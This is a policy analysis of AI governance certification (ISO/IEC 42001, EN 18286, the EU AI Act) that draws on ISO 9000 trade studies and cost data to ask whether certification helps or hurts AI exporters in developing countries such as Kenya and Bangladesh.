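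ISO/IEC 42001 leaves this choice to the firm, so the argument applies only weakly to it. The argument is stronger against technical standards and benchmarks, which have to define what they measure. Lewis and colleagues note that standards bodies have so far confined fundamental rights and ethics to technical reports that nobody has to follow. This leaves room for local definitions, but people go unprotected where no local rule exists. A standard would displace local expertise only if it fixed a definition that suits local conditions badly and firms dropped a better local test because of it. Local experts would then lose influence over the rules and some of the demand for their skills.

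To avoid this problem, Wasi and colleagues propose standardising how firms report fairness while leaving each country to set its own thresholds. Every AI system would carry a machine-readable label listing the fairness measure its maker used, the groups compared, the results and any known limits. The lender could report both approval figures, and Kenya and the EU could each apply their own law to the same label.

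The paper's labeling scheme handles the conflict over thresholds fairly well, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the label. Its core measures are bias, energy use and data provenance, whereas a health ministry in Dhaka might have put accuracy in Bengali first. The scheme would allow local additions, but a foreign buyer would have little reason to read them. The coalitions want trustworthiness measured comparably across countries, together with local evaluations. They object to who chooses the common measures.

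### Six questions that divide the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and it comes down to six questions.

1. Did ISO certification open export markets to developing countries? Supporters expect certified firms in poorer countries to have exported more, especially to buyers who didn't know them, while critics expect the gains to have gone mostly to rich countries and established exporters.
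2. Who asks AI suppliers for certificates, and what do they cost? Supporters expect the price to be modest beside the contracts it helps to win, and critics expect it to exclude small firms as more buyers make the certificate a condition.
3. Does certification change what firms do? If supporters are right, certified firms manage their risks better than before; if critics are right, many have mainly produced documents.
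4. How does world trade law treat AI standards? Supporters see rules that stop governments from using standards as disguised barriers, whereas critics expect those rules to favour standards that poorer countries didn't write and to protect them only weakly.
5. Who writes the AI standards? Supporters expect to find developing countries joining the committees and gaining influence there, and critics expect a few rich countries and large companies to do most of the drafting.
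6. Does demand for certificates create AI safety skills in developing countries? Supporters expect it to produce local auditors and testers, but critics think the work will go abroad or teach people to check paperwork rather than AI systems.

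## Whether ISO certification opened export markets to developing countries

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on trade, but economists have studied how ISO 9000, a family of quality management standards dating from 1987, affected exports. Developing countries whose firms became certified exported more, probably partly because of the certificates. But countries with few certificates seem to have lost sales as certification spread among their customers and competitors.

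### How certification spread

Bodas Freitas and Iizuka (2008), in *Standards compliance as an alternative learning opportunity under globalization in Latin America*, trace ISO 9000 to the British standard BS 5750. It appeared in 1979 and from 1981 had strong backing among British companies' suppliers and affiliates at home and abroad. Large manufacturers were also writing quality rules for their own suppliers, so a supplier with several big customers might have to follow several sets of rules. ISO published ISO 9000 in 1987 to offer a single standard instead.

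Europe adopted ISO 9000 fastest, partly because of European law. The single market programme of 1992 required a CE mark on certain products that affect public safety, and most of the procedures for earning the mark drew on ISO 9000. Certified firms therefore found the mark easier to get (Clougherty and Grajek, 2012, *International Standards and International Trade*). This gave a factory in Asia that wanted European customers a reason to certify, even though the standard was voluntary.

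By the end of 2001, firms in 161 countries held more than 510,000 certificates. The United Kingdom had over 66,000 and China over 57,000, while Iran had 618 and Bangladesh 38. In *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, Neumayer and Perkins (2004) used data on 130 countries from 1995 to 2001 to look for the causes of this unevenness. They took account of each country's earlier count because existing certification tends to lead to more. Countries had more certificates if they exported more to the EU and Japan, hosted more multinational companies, had colonial ties to Europe or had better telecommunications. Light regulation, a large manufacturing sector and high secondary school enrolment were also associated with more certificates, as was low productivity, perhaps because firms with more to improve had more to gain.

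In most of the surveys that Bodas Freitas and Iizuka reviewed, firms in rich and poor countries alike gave customers' requirements as their main reason for certifying, ahead of improving efficiency. Certified firms also have to check their own suppliers, and many did this by telling the suppliers to get certified too. In Latin America, where governments opened their economies to foreign trade and investment in the 1990s, the number of certificates grew faster than in the rest of the world. Bodas Freitas and Iizuka also used a 2004 survey of 62 firms in Chile's salmon industry. They concluded that foreign markets gave firms the motive to certify, but that success depended heavily on the firms' own skills and on the country's institutions and technical services.

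ISO's survey for 2024 counts 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates worldwide, according to *ISO Survey 2024* by the certification company GlobalSTD. China has 651,851 of them, or 44 percent, up from about 11 percent in 2001. India has 95,007, so the two countries together hold just over half. The United States has 28,783.

These totals are a poor guide to year-to-year growth. The survey counted 837,978 certificates in 2023, so the 2024 total would mean a 76 percent rise in one year for a standard that is nearly forty years old. The 2023 count is also lower than the 1,036,321 recorded for 2015. Certificates for occupational safety almost tripled between 2023 and 2024, and those for information security doubled. A change in who reported their certificates is a much more likely explanation than a sudden rush to certify under every standard at once. China's share is more reliable than any growth rate,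 but it too depends on how fully other countries reported.

### How economists measure the effect

The usual tool is the gravity model, which predicts how much one country sells to another from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them. Grajek (2004), in *Diffusion of ISO 9000 standards and international trade*, starts from its simplest form:

exports from *i* to *j* = *A* × (*Y*ᵢ × *Y*ⱼ) ÷ *D*ᵢⱼ

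*Y*ᵢ and *Y*ⱼ are the national incomes of the exporting and the buying country, and *A* is a constant. *D*ᵢⱼ is called distance, but it covers everything that makes trade between the two harder, including tariffs, freight costs, different languages and the difficulty of judging an unknown supplier. If nothing else changed, doubling Bangladesh's national income would double its exports to Germany, while doubling *D* would halve them. Certification matters in this model because it may raise or lower *D*.

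Most of the studies compare each pair of countries with itself over time. For example, they test whether Malawi's sales to Germany grew faster when the number of Malawian certificates did. Comparing Germany with Malawi would prove little, because Germany has more certificates and more trade, but also more of almost everything else that helps trade. The method used in these studies removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as a shared border or a colonial past, but not the influence of a new port or a customs reform that coincided with the growth in certificates.

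Clougherty and Grajek separate three effects by looking at where the certificates are. The number of certificates in the exporting country mainly measures signalling, but it also reflects any real improvement in how the firms work, and the two cannot be separated using trade data.

ISO certificates in the buying country can help foreign suppliers by replacing each customer's separate demands with one well-known document, but they can also hurt suppliers who must pay to get certified or lose the order. The data show only the net effect, so when economists find that certificates in the buying country reduce its imports, they infer that the cost of compliance outweighed the gain in information.

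Finally, two certified firms may understand each other better because they describe their procedures in the same terms. Clougherty and Grajek call this the common-language effect and measure it by multiplying the two countries' certificate rates. The effect should be strongest where both countries have many certificates, so countries with few should benefit least.

### More certificates at home, more certificates abroad

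Grajek applied the model to data from 1995 to 2001 on 101 countries that accounted for about four-fifths of world trade. When a country's ISO 9000 certificates rose by 10 percent, its exports to each partner rose by 0.27 percent on average. Its imports from each partner fell by 0.26 percent, which Grajek had not expected. If ISO 9000 were simply a common language, certificates in the buying country should have helped foreign suppliers as well.

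Grajek attributes this to newly certified buyers switching to certified suppliers, most of whom were in rich countries. The 30 OECD members, most of them rich, held 75 percent of the certificates in the sample. In trade among those members alone, more certificates in the buying country were associated with more imports, although that result failed one of the statistical checks. An uncertified supplier in Dhaka could therefore lose business when a German customer gets certified.

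*The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI* (Clougherty and Grajek 2006; journal version 2008) reported a result much more favorable to supporters of standards. It used data on 52 countries from 1995 to 2002 and divided the pairs of countries by level of development. A 10 percent increase in certificates in a developing country was associated with about 1.2 percent more exports to rich countries by one estimation method and 0.6 percent by another. Developing countries with more certificates also attracted more direct investment from rich countries. Certificates in rich countries had no such effect on trade or investment, and certificates in the buying country did not raise imports anywhere.

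Clougherty and Grajek attribute this difference to buyers' alternatives to a certificate. In a rich country, banks, trade associations and export agencies can put a foreign buyer in touch with a reliable supplier. Such services are scarcer in poor countries, so buyers rely more on certificates when choosing suppliers there, as the signalling argument predicts.

In 2012 the same two economists, Clougherty and Grajek, published the critics' best evidence. They covered 91 countries in 1995, 2000 and 2005, and this time they accounted for how trade between two countries depends on each one's links with all the others. When Australian firms get certified, they find it easier to deal with certified British firms, and some of the orders that go to Britain might otherwise have gone to Guatemala. In their simulation, a 10 percent rise in Australia's certificates increases its imports from the United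 Kingdom by 1.0 percent and from the United States by 0.4 percent, but reduces its imports from Mexico by 0.3 percent and from Guatemala by 1.2 percent.

The table gives their estimates for a few exporting countries, averaged over trading partners and years.

| Exporting country | Certificates per million people, 2005 | Change in exports when its own certificates rise by 10% | Change in exports when the buying country's certificates rise by 10% |
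|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 757 | +0.74% | +1.30% |
| Malaysia | 222 | +0.54% | +0.44% |
| China | 110 | +0.68% | −0.23% |
| South Africa | 67 | +0.55% | +0.27% |
| India | 23 | +0.59% | −0.65% |
| Pakistan | 13 | +0.55% | −1.11% |
| Bangladesh | 4 | +0.56% | −1.93% |
| Sudan | 1 | +0.56% | −2.07% |

Almost every country gained a similar amount from its own certificates, but the effect of other countries' certificates varied far more. It was negative for about half of the 91 countries, all of them developing countries or countries moving away from central planning. Twenty-two of the thirty countries that gained most were European. The spread of ISO 9000 still increased world trade overall, but it shifted part of that trade towards countries that already had many certificates.

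Malaysia and South Africa gained when certification spread in their customers' countries, so wealth alone did not determine which countries benefited. This suggests that a developing country can benefit if enough of its own firms get certified.

### How both results can hold

The 2006 and 2012 findings mostly concern different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the 2006 estimates, a developing country's exports rise when its own firms certify. The 2012 estimates also show this effect. Their discouraging result concerns certification by firms in the countries that buy those exports.

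Bangladesh's exports to a given country rise by 0.56 percent if its own ISO certificates increase by 10 percent, and fall by 1.93 percent if the buying country's certificates increase by the same proportion. To keep its exports steady, Bangladesh would have to increase its certificates about three and a half times as fast as the buying country increased its own.

A country that starts with very few certificates can increase its count quickly. Bangladesh had 38 certificates at the end of 2001 and 570 at the end of 2005, a fifteenfold rise, while the world total grew by about half. If the estimates held for changes that large, Bangladesh's own certificates would have raised its exports by about 16 percent, and the growth in certificates elsewhere would have reduced them by about 8 percent. If Bangladesh had stayed at 38 certificates, it would have had only the reduction. Neither percentage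 is very reliable, since the estimates are averages and counts from different years may not be comparable. But the calculation shows that a poor country can face a barrier and still increase its exports overall by certifying.

The estimated barrier also depends on whether the method includes the knock-on effects of each pair of countries' links with everyone else. Clougherty and Grajek first left these effects out. In that estimate, certificates in the buying country reduced imports only from countries with fewer than 0.31 certificates per million people, and by 2005 every country in the sample was above that level. The widespread losses appear once the knock-on effects are included. It is sensible to include them, because an order that moves from Guatemala to Britain is a real loss to Guatemala, but the method relies on an approximation. The evidence that poor countries with few certificates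 lost ground is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much any one of them lost.

The two papers still disagree about rich countries, which gained nothing from their own certificates in the 2006 paper but gained at least as much as poor countries in the 2012 paper. The later study covers more countries, measures changes over five years and separates out the effect of a common language, and any of these might explain the difference. The later result weakens the claim that certificates help developing countries in particular, but not the claim that developing countries benefit.

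Together, the two papers suggest that critics are right to call certification less voluntary than it looks. A Bangladeshi exporter without ISO 9001 certification may lose customers because of decisions made in Hamburg or Milan. But the same estimates are no reason for that exporter to avoid certification, unless it costs more than the extra sales are worth.

### Whether it matters who accredits the certifier

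*The effects of cooperation in accreditation on international trade* (Blind, Mangelsdorf and Pohlisch, 2018) describes a case study of surgical instrument makers in Pakistan. The makers had ISO certificates, but multinational customers kept checking their quality. The customers doubted the local certifiers because nobody was supervising those certifiers effectively.

Mutual recognition among accreditors is meant to prevent such doubts. Blind and colleagues tested whether it helps trade, using data from 1999 to 2012. They added a variable to the gravity model for whether each country's accreditor had signed the IAF's recognition arrangement, the forerunner of Global ACI's. Sixteen accreditors signed when the arrangement began in 1998, and 78 had signed by April 2017.

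In trade among developing countries, signing the arrangement almost doubled the effect of an exporting country's certificates on its exports to countries that had not signed. Certificates in the buying country helped exporters only if that country's accreditor had signed. Where both countries had signed, the extra benefit shrank as certificates became more common, which the researchers had not predicted. They suggest that signatories may already be making better goods and competing on price.

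The arrangement made no statistically clear difference to exports from developing countries to rich ones. The certificates themselves did, and a 10 percent increase in certificates was associated with at least 3 percent more exports. Blind and colleagues think that companies in rich countries have, and can afford, other ways of checking their suppliers, such as their own company standards. Buyers in developing countries have fewer options, so they rely more on the accreditor.

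This finding is useful to a government deciding whether to invest in accreditation, but it should be read cautiously for two reasons. Blind and colleagues count every country outside the OECD as less developed, which puts Singapore and Hong Kong in the same group as Malawi. Their equation also has no separate term for whether a country's accreditor has signed the arrangement. If a country reformed its customs service at about the time its accreditor signed, the estimated effect of its certificates could include trade that resulted from the reform.

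The 3 percent figure is also much higher than those in the table above, mainly because it leaves out the knock-on effects on trade with other countries. Clougherty and Grajek's average for all exporting countries was 2.7 percent before they included those effects and about 0.75 percent afterwards. Grajek's 0.27 percent is based on year-to-year changes, which would miss any gain that takes longer to appear.

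### Whether exporters certify because they already export

All of these studies have difficulty telling whether certification increases exports or exporting leads firms to certify. Neumayer and Perkins found that countries exporting more to the EU and Japan later gained more certificates, and firms say they certify because customers ask them to. If a Chilean salmon farm wins a Japanese customer and then certifies to keep it, certificates and exports rise together even though the export came first.

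In their 2006 paper, Clougherty and Grajek argue that trade between one pair of countries is usually too small to affect how many firms certify nationwide. This is reasonable for a country with many markets, but less so for one that exports mostly to one large customer. They also checked whether next year's certificates predicted this year's exports, which would suggest that exports come first, and found no sign of this in the result for developing countries. But a second check compared two methods that should agree if certification isn't responding to trade, and they gave the estimates of 1.2 and 0.6 percent, a warning sign about that result. Clougherty and Grajek advise caution about the size of the effect but still believe it exists.

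In their 2012 study, Clougherty and Grajek used certificates for ISO 14000, the environmental management standards, as an instrumental variable, meaning something that rises and falls with ISO 9000 certificates but has no direct link to exports. Firms in a given country get both kinds of certificate through the same institutions, so countries where one is easy to obtain tend to have many of the other. Clougherty and Grajek argue that firms adopt ISO 14000 mainly because of environmental policy at home, and they cite research that found no link between a country's dependence on exports and its number of ISO 14000 certificates. Blind and colleagues use the same instrument.

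The evidence from Latin America makes this choice look weaker. Bodas Freitas and Iizuka report that large global buyers also cared about environmental management, and that exposure to foreign markets encouraged firms to adopt both standards. If a Japanese supermarket asks the salmon farm for both certificates, exporting leads the farm to get the environmental one too, so that certificate can't be used to isolate the effect of ISO 9000.

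The results are also a little puzzling. If exporting had been driving certification, using an instrument to remove that influence should probably have reduced the estimated benefit of a country's own certificates. Instead, the basic estimate rose from 0.06 to 0.11 in the version of the model that Clougherty and Grajek prefer. This doesn't refute their result, because they had warned that the direction of the bias was hard to predict once the common-language effect was included.

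*Entry Into Export Markets And Quality Certifications* uses data on individual firms in 111 developing countries between 2006 and 2013, mostly from World Bank surveys. After adjusting for the possibility that exporting leads to certification, it reports that ISO certificates enabled firms to enter foreign markets. Blind and colleagues summarise several similar studies. In one, Martincus and colleagues found that certified firms in Argentina increased the volume of their exports and sold to more countries between 1998 and 2006. In another, Hudson and Orviska found that firms selling only at home were the least likely to have an international certificate, which could be because certification helps firms export or because exporting leads firms to get certified.

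Firm studies can also overstate the benefit to a country's exports. If a certified shirt factory in Dhaka takes an order from an uncertified one across the road, a survey will record a benefit from certification, but Bangladesh has exported nothing extra. National trade figures do not have this problem. Both kinds of evidence agree, which strengthens the case for a real effect. In all four of the national studies described here, a developing country's own certificates were associated with higher exports, and Potoski and Prakash, whose work Blind and colleagues also review, found the same in 2009.

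The research makes it likely that ISO 9000 certification caused some increase in exports from developing countries, but the size of the increase is much less certain. None of the researchers could assign certificates to firms at random. A government that subsidises certification could get a better estimate by allocating the subsidies by lottery among the firms that apply.

### How far this carries over to AI

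The national studies measure trade in goods. If the lender in Nairobi licensed its credit-scoring model to a European bank, the sale would not appear in their trade figures because nothing would pass through customs. The spread of ISO 9000 also depended on manufacturing. Countries with large manufacturing sectors tended to have more certificates, and big manufacturers made their suppliers certify. A country with a few AI firms and no such supply chains might see much less demand for certificates.

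But certification should matter more when buyers can't easily judge quality. Clougherty and Grajek cite research by Terlaak and King, who found that certified facilities grew faster when buyers had many suppliers to choose from and could not easily see how they differed. Buyers would have the same difficulty judging an unfamiliar AI model from an unfamiliar firm.

But the bank can also test the model by running it on several thousand of its own past loans and checking how well the scores predict who repaid. A buyer of brake pads can test a sample too, but the next batch may be worse, so it helps that ISO 9001 governs how the factory makes every batch. Each copy of a model is identical, so the buyer learns more from one good test. A certificate becomes more useful after the sale, when the lender updates the model or the bank's borrowers change, because the bank then has to rely on how the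 lender manages its work. ISO 9000's trade record is therefore probably a better guide to AI that suppliers keep updating than to a model a customer buys once and checks itself.

The losses of countries that certified late may be the most important lesson. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 survey lists 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, so it can't be used to compare how widely countries have adopted that standard. But if European customers come to prefer certified suppliers while Kenya has only a handful, Kenyan firms could lose orders in the way the 2012 estimates suggest. The risk would be greatest in the early years, when a country has too few certificates to benefit from other countries' adoption. It would be smaller if customers saw certification as only a minor advantage.

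The finding on investment may apply to AI more easily than the finding on exports. A foreign company that wants to buy or partner with an AI firm in Nairobi has to judge how the firm is run, and a management certificate is directly relevant to that. The investor would presumably still send its own people to look at the models.

Mutual recognition may help AI firms most in markets close to home. A large European bank has specialists who can question the lender about its model, whether or not other countries recognise the Kenyan accreditor. A small bank in Uganda may have no such specialists, which gives it more reason to rely on a certificate from a certifier whose accreditor is recognised abroad. If AI follows the pattern that Blind and colleagues found for goods, recognition of Kenya's accreditor for AI would help the lender's sales more in Uganda than in Europe.

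## Who asks AI suppliers for certificates and what they cost

The Nairobi lender can lose European orders to certified rivals only if European buyers care about the certificate. Some evidently do, but so far ISO/IEC 42001 looks more like a selling point than a condition of sale. European law will put more pressure on the lender, because from December 2027 the EU AI Act will impose duties on any company that sells a credit-scoring model in Europe. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate won't be enough to meet those duties.

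In most countries, a small firm pays a few thousand dollars in fees for a comparable certificate. But preparing for the audit can cost more than the audit itself, and a firm of ten people has far fewer sales to spread the total over than a firm of a thousand.

### Who holds the certificate and who asks for it

AWS, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. According to CEPA, AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified only parts of their AI operations. Corporate customers value the certificates as evidence that an outside auditor has looked at how a company manages its AI.

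Smaller suppliers have followed, including some in developing and emerging economies. Snode Technologies, a South African cyber-defence company, announced its certificate in ITWeb's *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026). A month later the head of 1Stream, another South African company, announced one for its AI voice agents, which talk to other companies' customers (von Maltitz, 2026, *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI*). Saudi Arabia's standards body, which uses AI to validate data in its laboratories, obtained a certificate from BSI.

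The Malaysian technology company Aventra Group gave a commercial reason for certifying in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants* (2026). It complained that clients' legal and risk teams spend months reviewing new software, and said its certificate lets them "entirely bypass" this review. A bank that skipped its review would be making a mistake, because the auditors did not have to test Aventra's software. In *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, Lagonsin (2026) writes only that the certificate held by Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric door systems, may ease procurement checks in government, healthcare and finance.

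Most of these accounts come from companies that have just paid for a certificate and have an interest in calling it valuable. KPMG Canada (2026), which is also certified, reports that boards and regulators increasingly ask how organisations govern AI. But KPMG advises clients on AI governance, and a supplier could answer that question without a certificate. CEPA does not name any buyer that requires one. Tender documents and supply contracts would be better evidence of demand than press releases because they show what buyers require.

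It is also hard to say how many firms hold the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or where they are, because GlobalSTD's summary of ISO's survey leaves it out. Aventra put the worldwide total at fewer than 400 organisations in October 2026, with fewer than ten in Malaysia. It gave no source, and it has an interest in a low figure because it advertises its place in an "elite tier". If the number is even roughly right, there is one certified AI organisation for about every 3,700 ISO 9001 certificates. A buyer who insisted on ISO/IEC 42001 today would rule out nearly every supplier, including most European ones. The losses that uncertified exporters suffered as ISO 9000 spread are therefore unlikely to have begun for AI, and Kenyan firms still have time to respond.

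### What the EU AI Act will require, and when

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or screen job applicants (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*). If the Nairobi lender licenses its scoring model to a European bank, the lender becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system and the bank becomes the "deployer", with duties of its own.

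Boyes (2026), in *ISO 42001 helps organisations prepare for the realities of AI governance*, warns South African firms that the EU AI Act may apply to them even though South Africa has no AI law. The warning is sound, but Boyes bases it on handling EU residents' data, whereas the Act applies when a company puts its system on the EU market or people in the EU use the output. A Johannesburg firm that scores only South African borrowers for South African banks is unlikely to be covered.

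The high-risk rules are late because the standards are late. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) attributes a burden "heavier than expected" to the missing standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. The law took effect on 27 July 2026 and also simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's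 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The postponement is of limited help to a small foreign supplier because only one of the standards was ready by October 2026. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues could cite the clauses of that standard, which had been through public consultation, but confidentiality rules kept them from describing the other main drafts in detail. A European company with an expert on the drafting committee can begin adapting its product to those drafts, while the Nairobi lender has to wait for publication and then do the same work in less time.

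The Act doesn't require the lender to buy a certificate, because under the text adopted in 2024, makers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance. But Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, points out that deployers can't pass their compliance risk on to vendors. That gives the bank's lawyers a reason to ask for an independent audit, so a certificate could become a condition of sale even though the law doesn't require one.

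### Why a supplier may need two standards

The one finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management for providers of AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, and as a route to compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system. The law firm CMS says in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the 2025 draft turns Article 17 into controls that a company can put in place and an auditor can check.

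EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions don't match the quality system the Act requires. ISO/IEC 42001 is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, while EN 18286 is for providers and supports a law meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

The difference would matter to the market traders whom the Nairobi lender's model underrates. The lender got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate despite rating unfair refusals as a minor risk. That rating should be harder to defend under EN 18286, because a regulator can check the lender's assessment against the law. How much harder will depend partly on the standards for risk management and data quality, which are still unfinished.

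CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission recognised it as a harmonised standard in a decision that took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This status brings a presumption of compliance, so a regulator has to show that the lender's quality system falls short of Article 17, instead of the lender having to persuade the regulator that it complies.

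EN 18286 gives that protection in only one of the ten areas for which the Commission requested standards, which include risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A lender that follows the standard fully gets no presumption that its training data are adequate or that its scores are accurate.

A supplier might want both the ISO standard and EN 18286 because they serve different customers. A European bank's lawyers will care first about Article 17. A bank in Singapore or Kampala has no reason to care about it but may recognise the ISO certificate. CEPA expects that companies will probably adopt both standards, and that large ones can absorb the duplication but small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. The standards documents are a small part of the expense. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80.

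A firm that sells only in Europe could reasonably skip ISO/IEC 42001 unless its customers ask for it, and one that sells only in East Africa could skip EN 18286. Firms that export to several regions are the most likely to pay for both, but they also have the most sales over which to spread the cost.

### What certification costs

The World Bank collected prices in eight countries for certification to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. These prices are a reasonable guide to what ISO/IEC 42001 certification costs, because both are management system standards and certifiers audit organizations against them in much the same way.

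| Country | Main price (US$) | What it covers | Further charges (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,000 to 11,500 | Total cost, from small companies to larger ones | Not given |
| United States | 5,000 to 8,000 | First certification of a firm with fewer than 10 staff and one site | Consultants at 500 to 1,500 a day; annual audits |
| Brazil | 1,096 to 1,800 | Certification of a very small or small business | 2,783 for consulting and project support |
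| China | 940 | Application fee | 942 a year; consultants at 959 a day |
| Mexico | 546 | Issue of the certificate | 1,147 per auditor per day; 137 for administration |
| Viet Nam | 1,035 to 1,862 | Total cost, usually with consulting | Training, from some providers |
| Ethiopia | 700 to 5,000 | ISO certification in general, including preparation | Not given |
| Bangladesh | 458 to 606 | Registration, for ISO certification in general | 87 for the certificate; 43 for renewal; 35 for inspection |

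The prices are too inconsistent to rank the countries. Most come from the websites of firms that sell certification or related services, the Brazilian ones date from 2016, and the entries cover different things. For example, the $546 listed for Mexico excludes the auditors' time. An audit that took four auditor-days would cost $5,271 with the administrative fee, about as much as in the United States. The Bangladeshi prices are so low that a European buyer would want to know who accredits the certifier.

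Even so, the table suggests that audit fees alone don't shut small firms out. The World Bank says that fees may be similar across countries, but that firms in developing countries spend relatively more on other parts of getting certified, such as consultants, new technology and travel. Brazil's figures fit this, since a small business there pays about 1.5 times as much for consulting and project support as for the certificate. In a survey cited by the World Bank of 22 Ethiopian firms seeking certificates required by Ethiopia's own rules, firms complained about time and complexity as well as money.

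Audit fees and preparation costs will probably both be higher for AI. ISO/IEC 42001 audits require auditors with AI experience, who can charge more. Preparation costs also depend on what a firm already has in place. Aventra already held an information security certificate and added its AI procedures to the same system, so it could build on existing policies, internal audits and management reviews. A young company in Dhaka with no certificate would have to create all of these first.

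The supply of auditors also affects the price. Germany has over 180 times as many ISO 9001 auditors per person as Ethiopia, which has fewer than 100 in all. Ethiopia may still have enough, because far fewer of its firms want an audit. If 100 auditors each worked 100 days a year, they could complete 2,500 four-day audits a year. A shortage is more likely in particular fields. Few of those auditors can have spent a year working with AI, and if none has, an Ethiopian AI firm will have to pay for one to fly in from abroad.

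### Where the $425,000 figure comes from

The main messages at the head of the World Bank's chapter give a much larger cost for "certification of compliance", up to $425,000 for a firm in a developing country, including testing and related investment. Anyone who reads only this summary could easily be misled, because the chapter later describes the figure as the average fixed cost to exporters of meeting technical regulations in foreign markets. An average can't also be an upper limit, and a technical regulation is different from a voluntary management standard. Meeting a foreign safety rule may require a factory to buy new machinery, which is separate from the certifier's fee.

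The figure matches a 2005 World Bank working paper by Keith Maskus, Tsunehiro Otsuki and John Wilson, *The Cost of Compliance with Product Standards for Firms in Developing Countries*. Using a survey of firms in 16 developing countries, they estimated that compliance had a fixed cost of about $425,000 per firm, and that each 1 percent increase in the investment needed for compliance raised production costs by 0.06 to 0.13 percent. The fixed cost averaged about 4.7 percent of a firm's value added, which suggests that many of the firms had a value added of several million dollars a year. Quoting the figure as the price of an ISO certificate would be wrong, especially for a ten-person AI company.

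The AI Act is a closer match for that kind of cost, because its duties are mandatory and apply to the system itself. Mills attributes to the European Commission an estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain kinds of high-risk system. A per-system cost weighs more heavily on small suppliers, since a firm of ten people with one product would pay about as much as a firm of a thousand with one product.

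### How much a firm must sell to recover the cost

Certification pays for itself when the profit on the extra sales it brings is at least as large as its cost:

extra sales needed = cost of certification ÷ profit margin on those sales

Suppose, with invented figures, that certification costs a firm $30,000 over the three years a certificate lasts, including the auditors' fees, their travel and all the preparation. If the firm keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of exports after paying the costs of serving the customer, it needs $150,000 of extra exports over the three years, or $50,000 a year, to recover that cost.

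That sum is the same for a firm of 10 people and a firm of 1,000. If each has annual sales of $30,000 per employee, the small firm needs extra exports worth about 17 percent of its $300,000 in sales, while the large firm needs less than 0.2 percent of its $30 million, which it might get from one customer ordering slightly more.

In reality a larger firm pays more, because its audit takes longer. If it paid ten times as much as the small firm, it would need $500,000 of extra exports a year, or 1.7 percent of its sales, which is still only a tenth of the share the small firm would need.

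The World Bank reports that OECD countries, China and Singapore have subsidised certification through vouchers, grants or cheap loans, but that there is little evidence on which mix of policies works best. A voucher covering half the cost would lower the small firm's target to $25,000 a year.

Firms can also share some of the expense. Each still needs its own audit, because each has its own management system, but they can hire a consultant together and book the auditors for a single trip. Suppose the $30,000 consists of $10,000 in audit fees, $6,000 in travel and $14,000 in preparation. If six firms in Nairobi split the travel and hired one consultant to prepare them all for $24,000, each would pay $10,000 for its audit, $1,000 for travel and $4,000 for preparation. The total of $15,000 is the same as with the voucher, at no cost to the taxpayer.

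| Arrangement | Cost over three years | Extra exports needed each year | As a share of sales, firm of 10 | As a share of sales, firm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $30,000 | $50,000 | 16.7% | 0.17% |
| Half-price voucher, or six firms sharing | $15,000 | $25,000 | 8.3% | 0.08% |
| Sharing, with a half-price voucher on top | $7,500 | $12,500 | 4.2% | 0.04% |

The last column is a good reason to limit vouchers to small firms, since the large firm would certify anyway. If the six firms share a consultant who gives them all the same documents with the names changed, their certificates will be cheaper, but buyers will learn less from them.

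AI firms have an advantage over factories. A shirt exporter has to buy cloth for every order, but the lender has already built its model and can license it again at little cost. If the lender kept 60 cents of each extra dollar, it would need less than $17,000 of extra exports a year to break even, even without help.

A small firm's bigger difficulty is that it must pay for the certificate before it knows whether the certificate will win any business. If the firm of ten has a one-in-four chance of winning one new contract, and keeps 20 cents of each dollar in sales, the contract must be worth $200,000 a year for the certificate to break even on average. That is two-thirds of the firm's current sales. A large firm bids for many contracts and can count on winning some. The risk also makes a cheap loan less helpful to a small firm than a grant, because the firm must repay the loan even if it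 wins no contract.

In the World Bank's review of research on firms that adopted standards, 13 of 16 results on profit growth were positive and two were negative. In the negative cases, the higher prices firms could charge didn't cover the cost of compliance. But a firm that expects to lose money on a certificate usually won't buy one, so these results are weak evidence of how certification would affect the profits of firms that didn't get certified.

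A buyer can remove much of the uncertainty, as one of the World Bank's examples shows. Colombian coffee farmers in a Nespresso supplier programme knew which buyer they were investing for. They invested an extra $297 per hectare and spent 11 cents more on each kilogram, and their gross earnings were 10 percent higher than those of farmers outside the programme. The Nairobi lender would be in a similar position if the European bank promised to sign once the certificate arrived.

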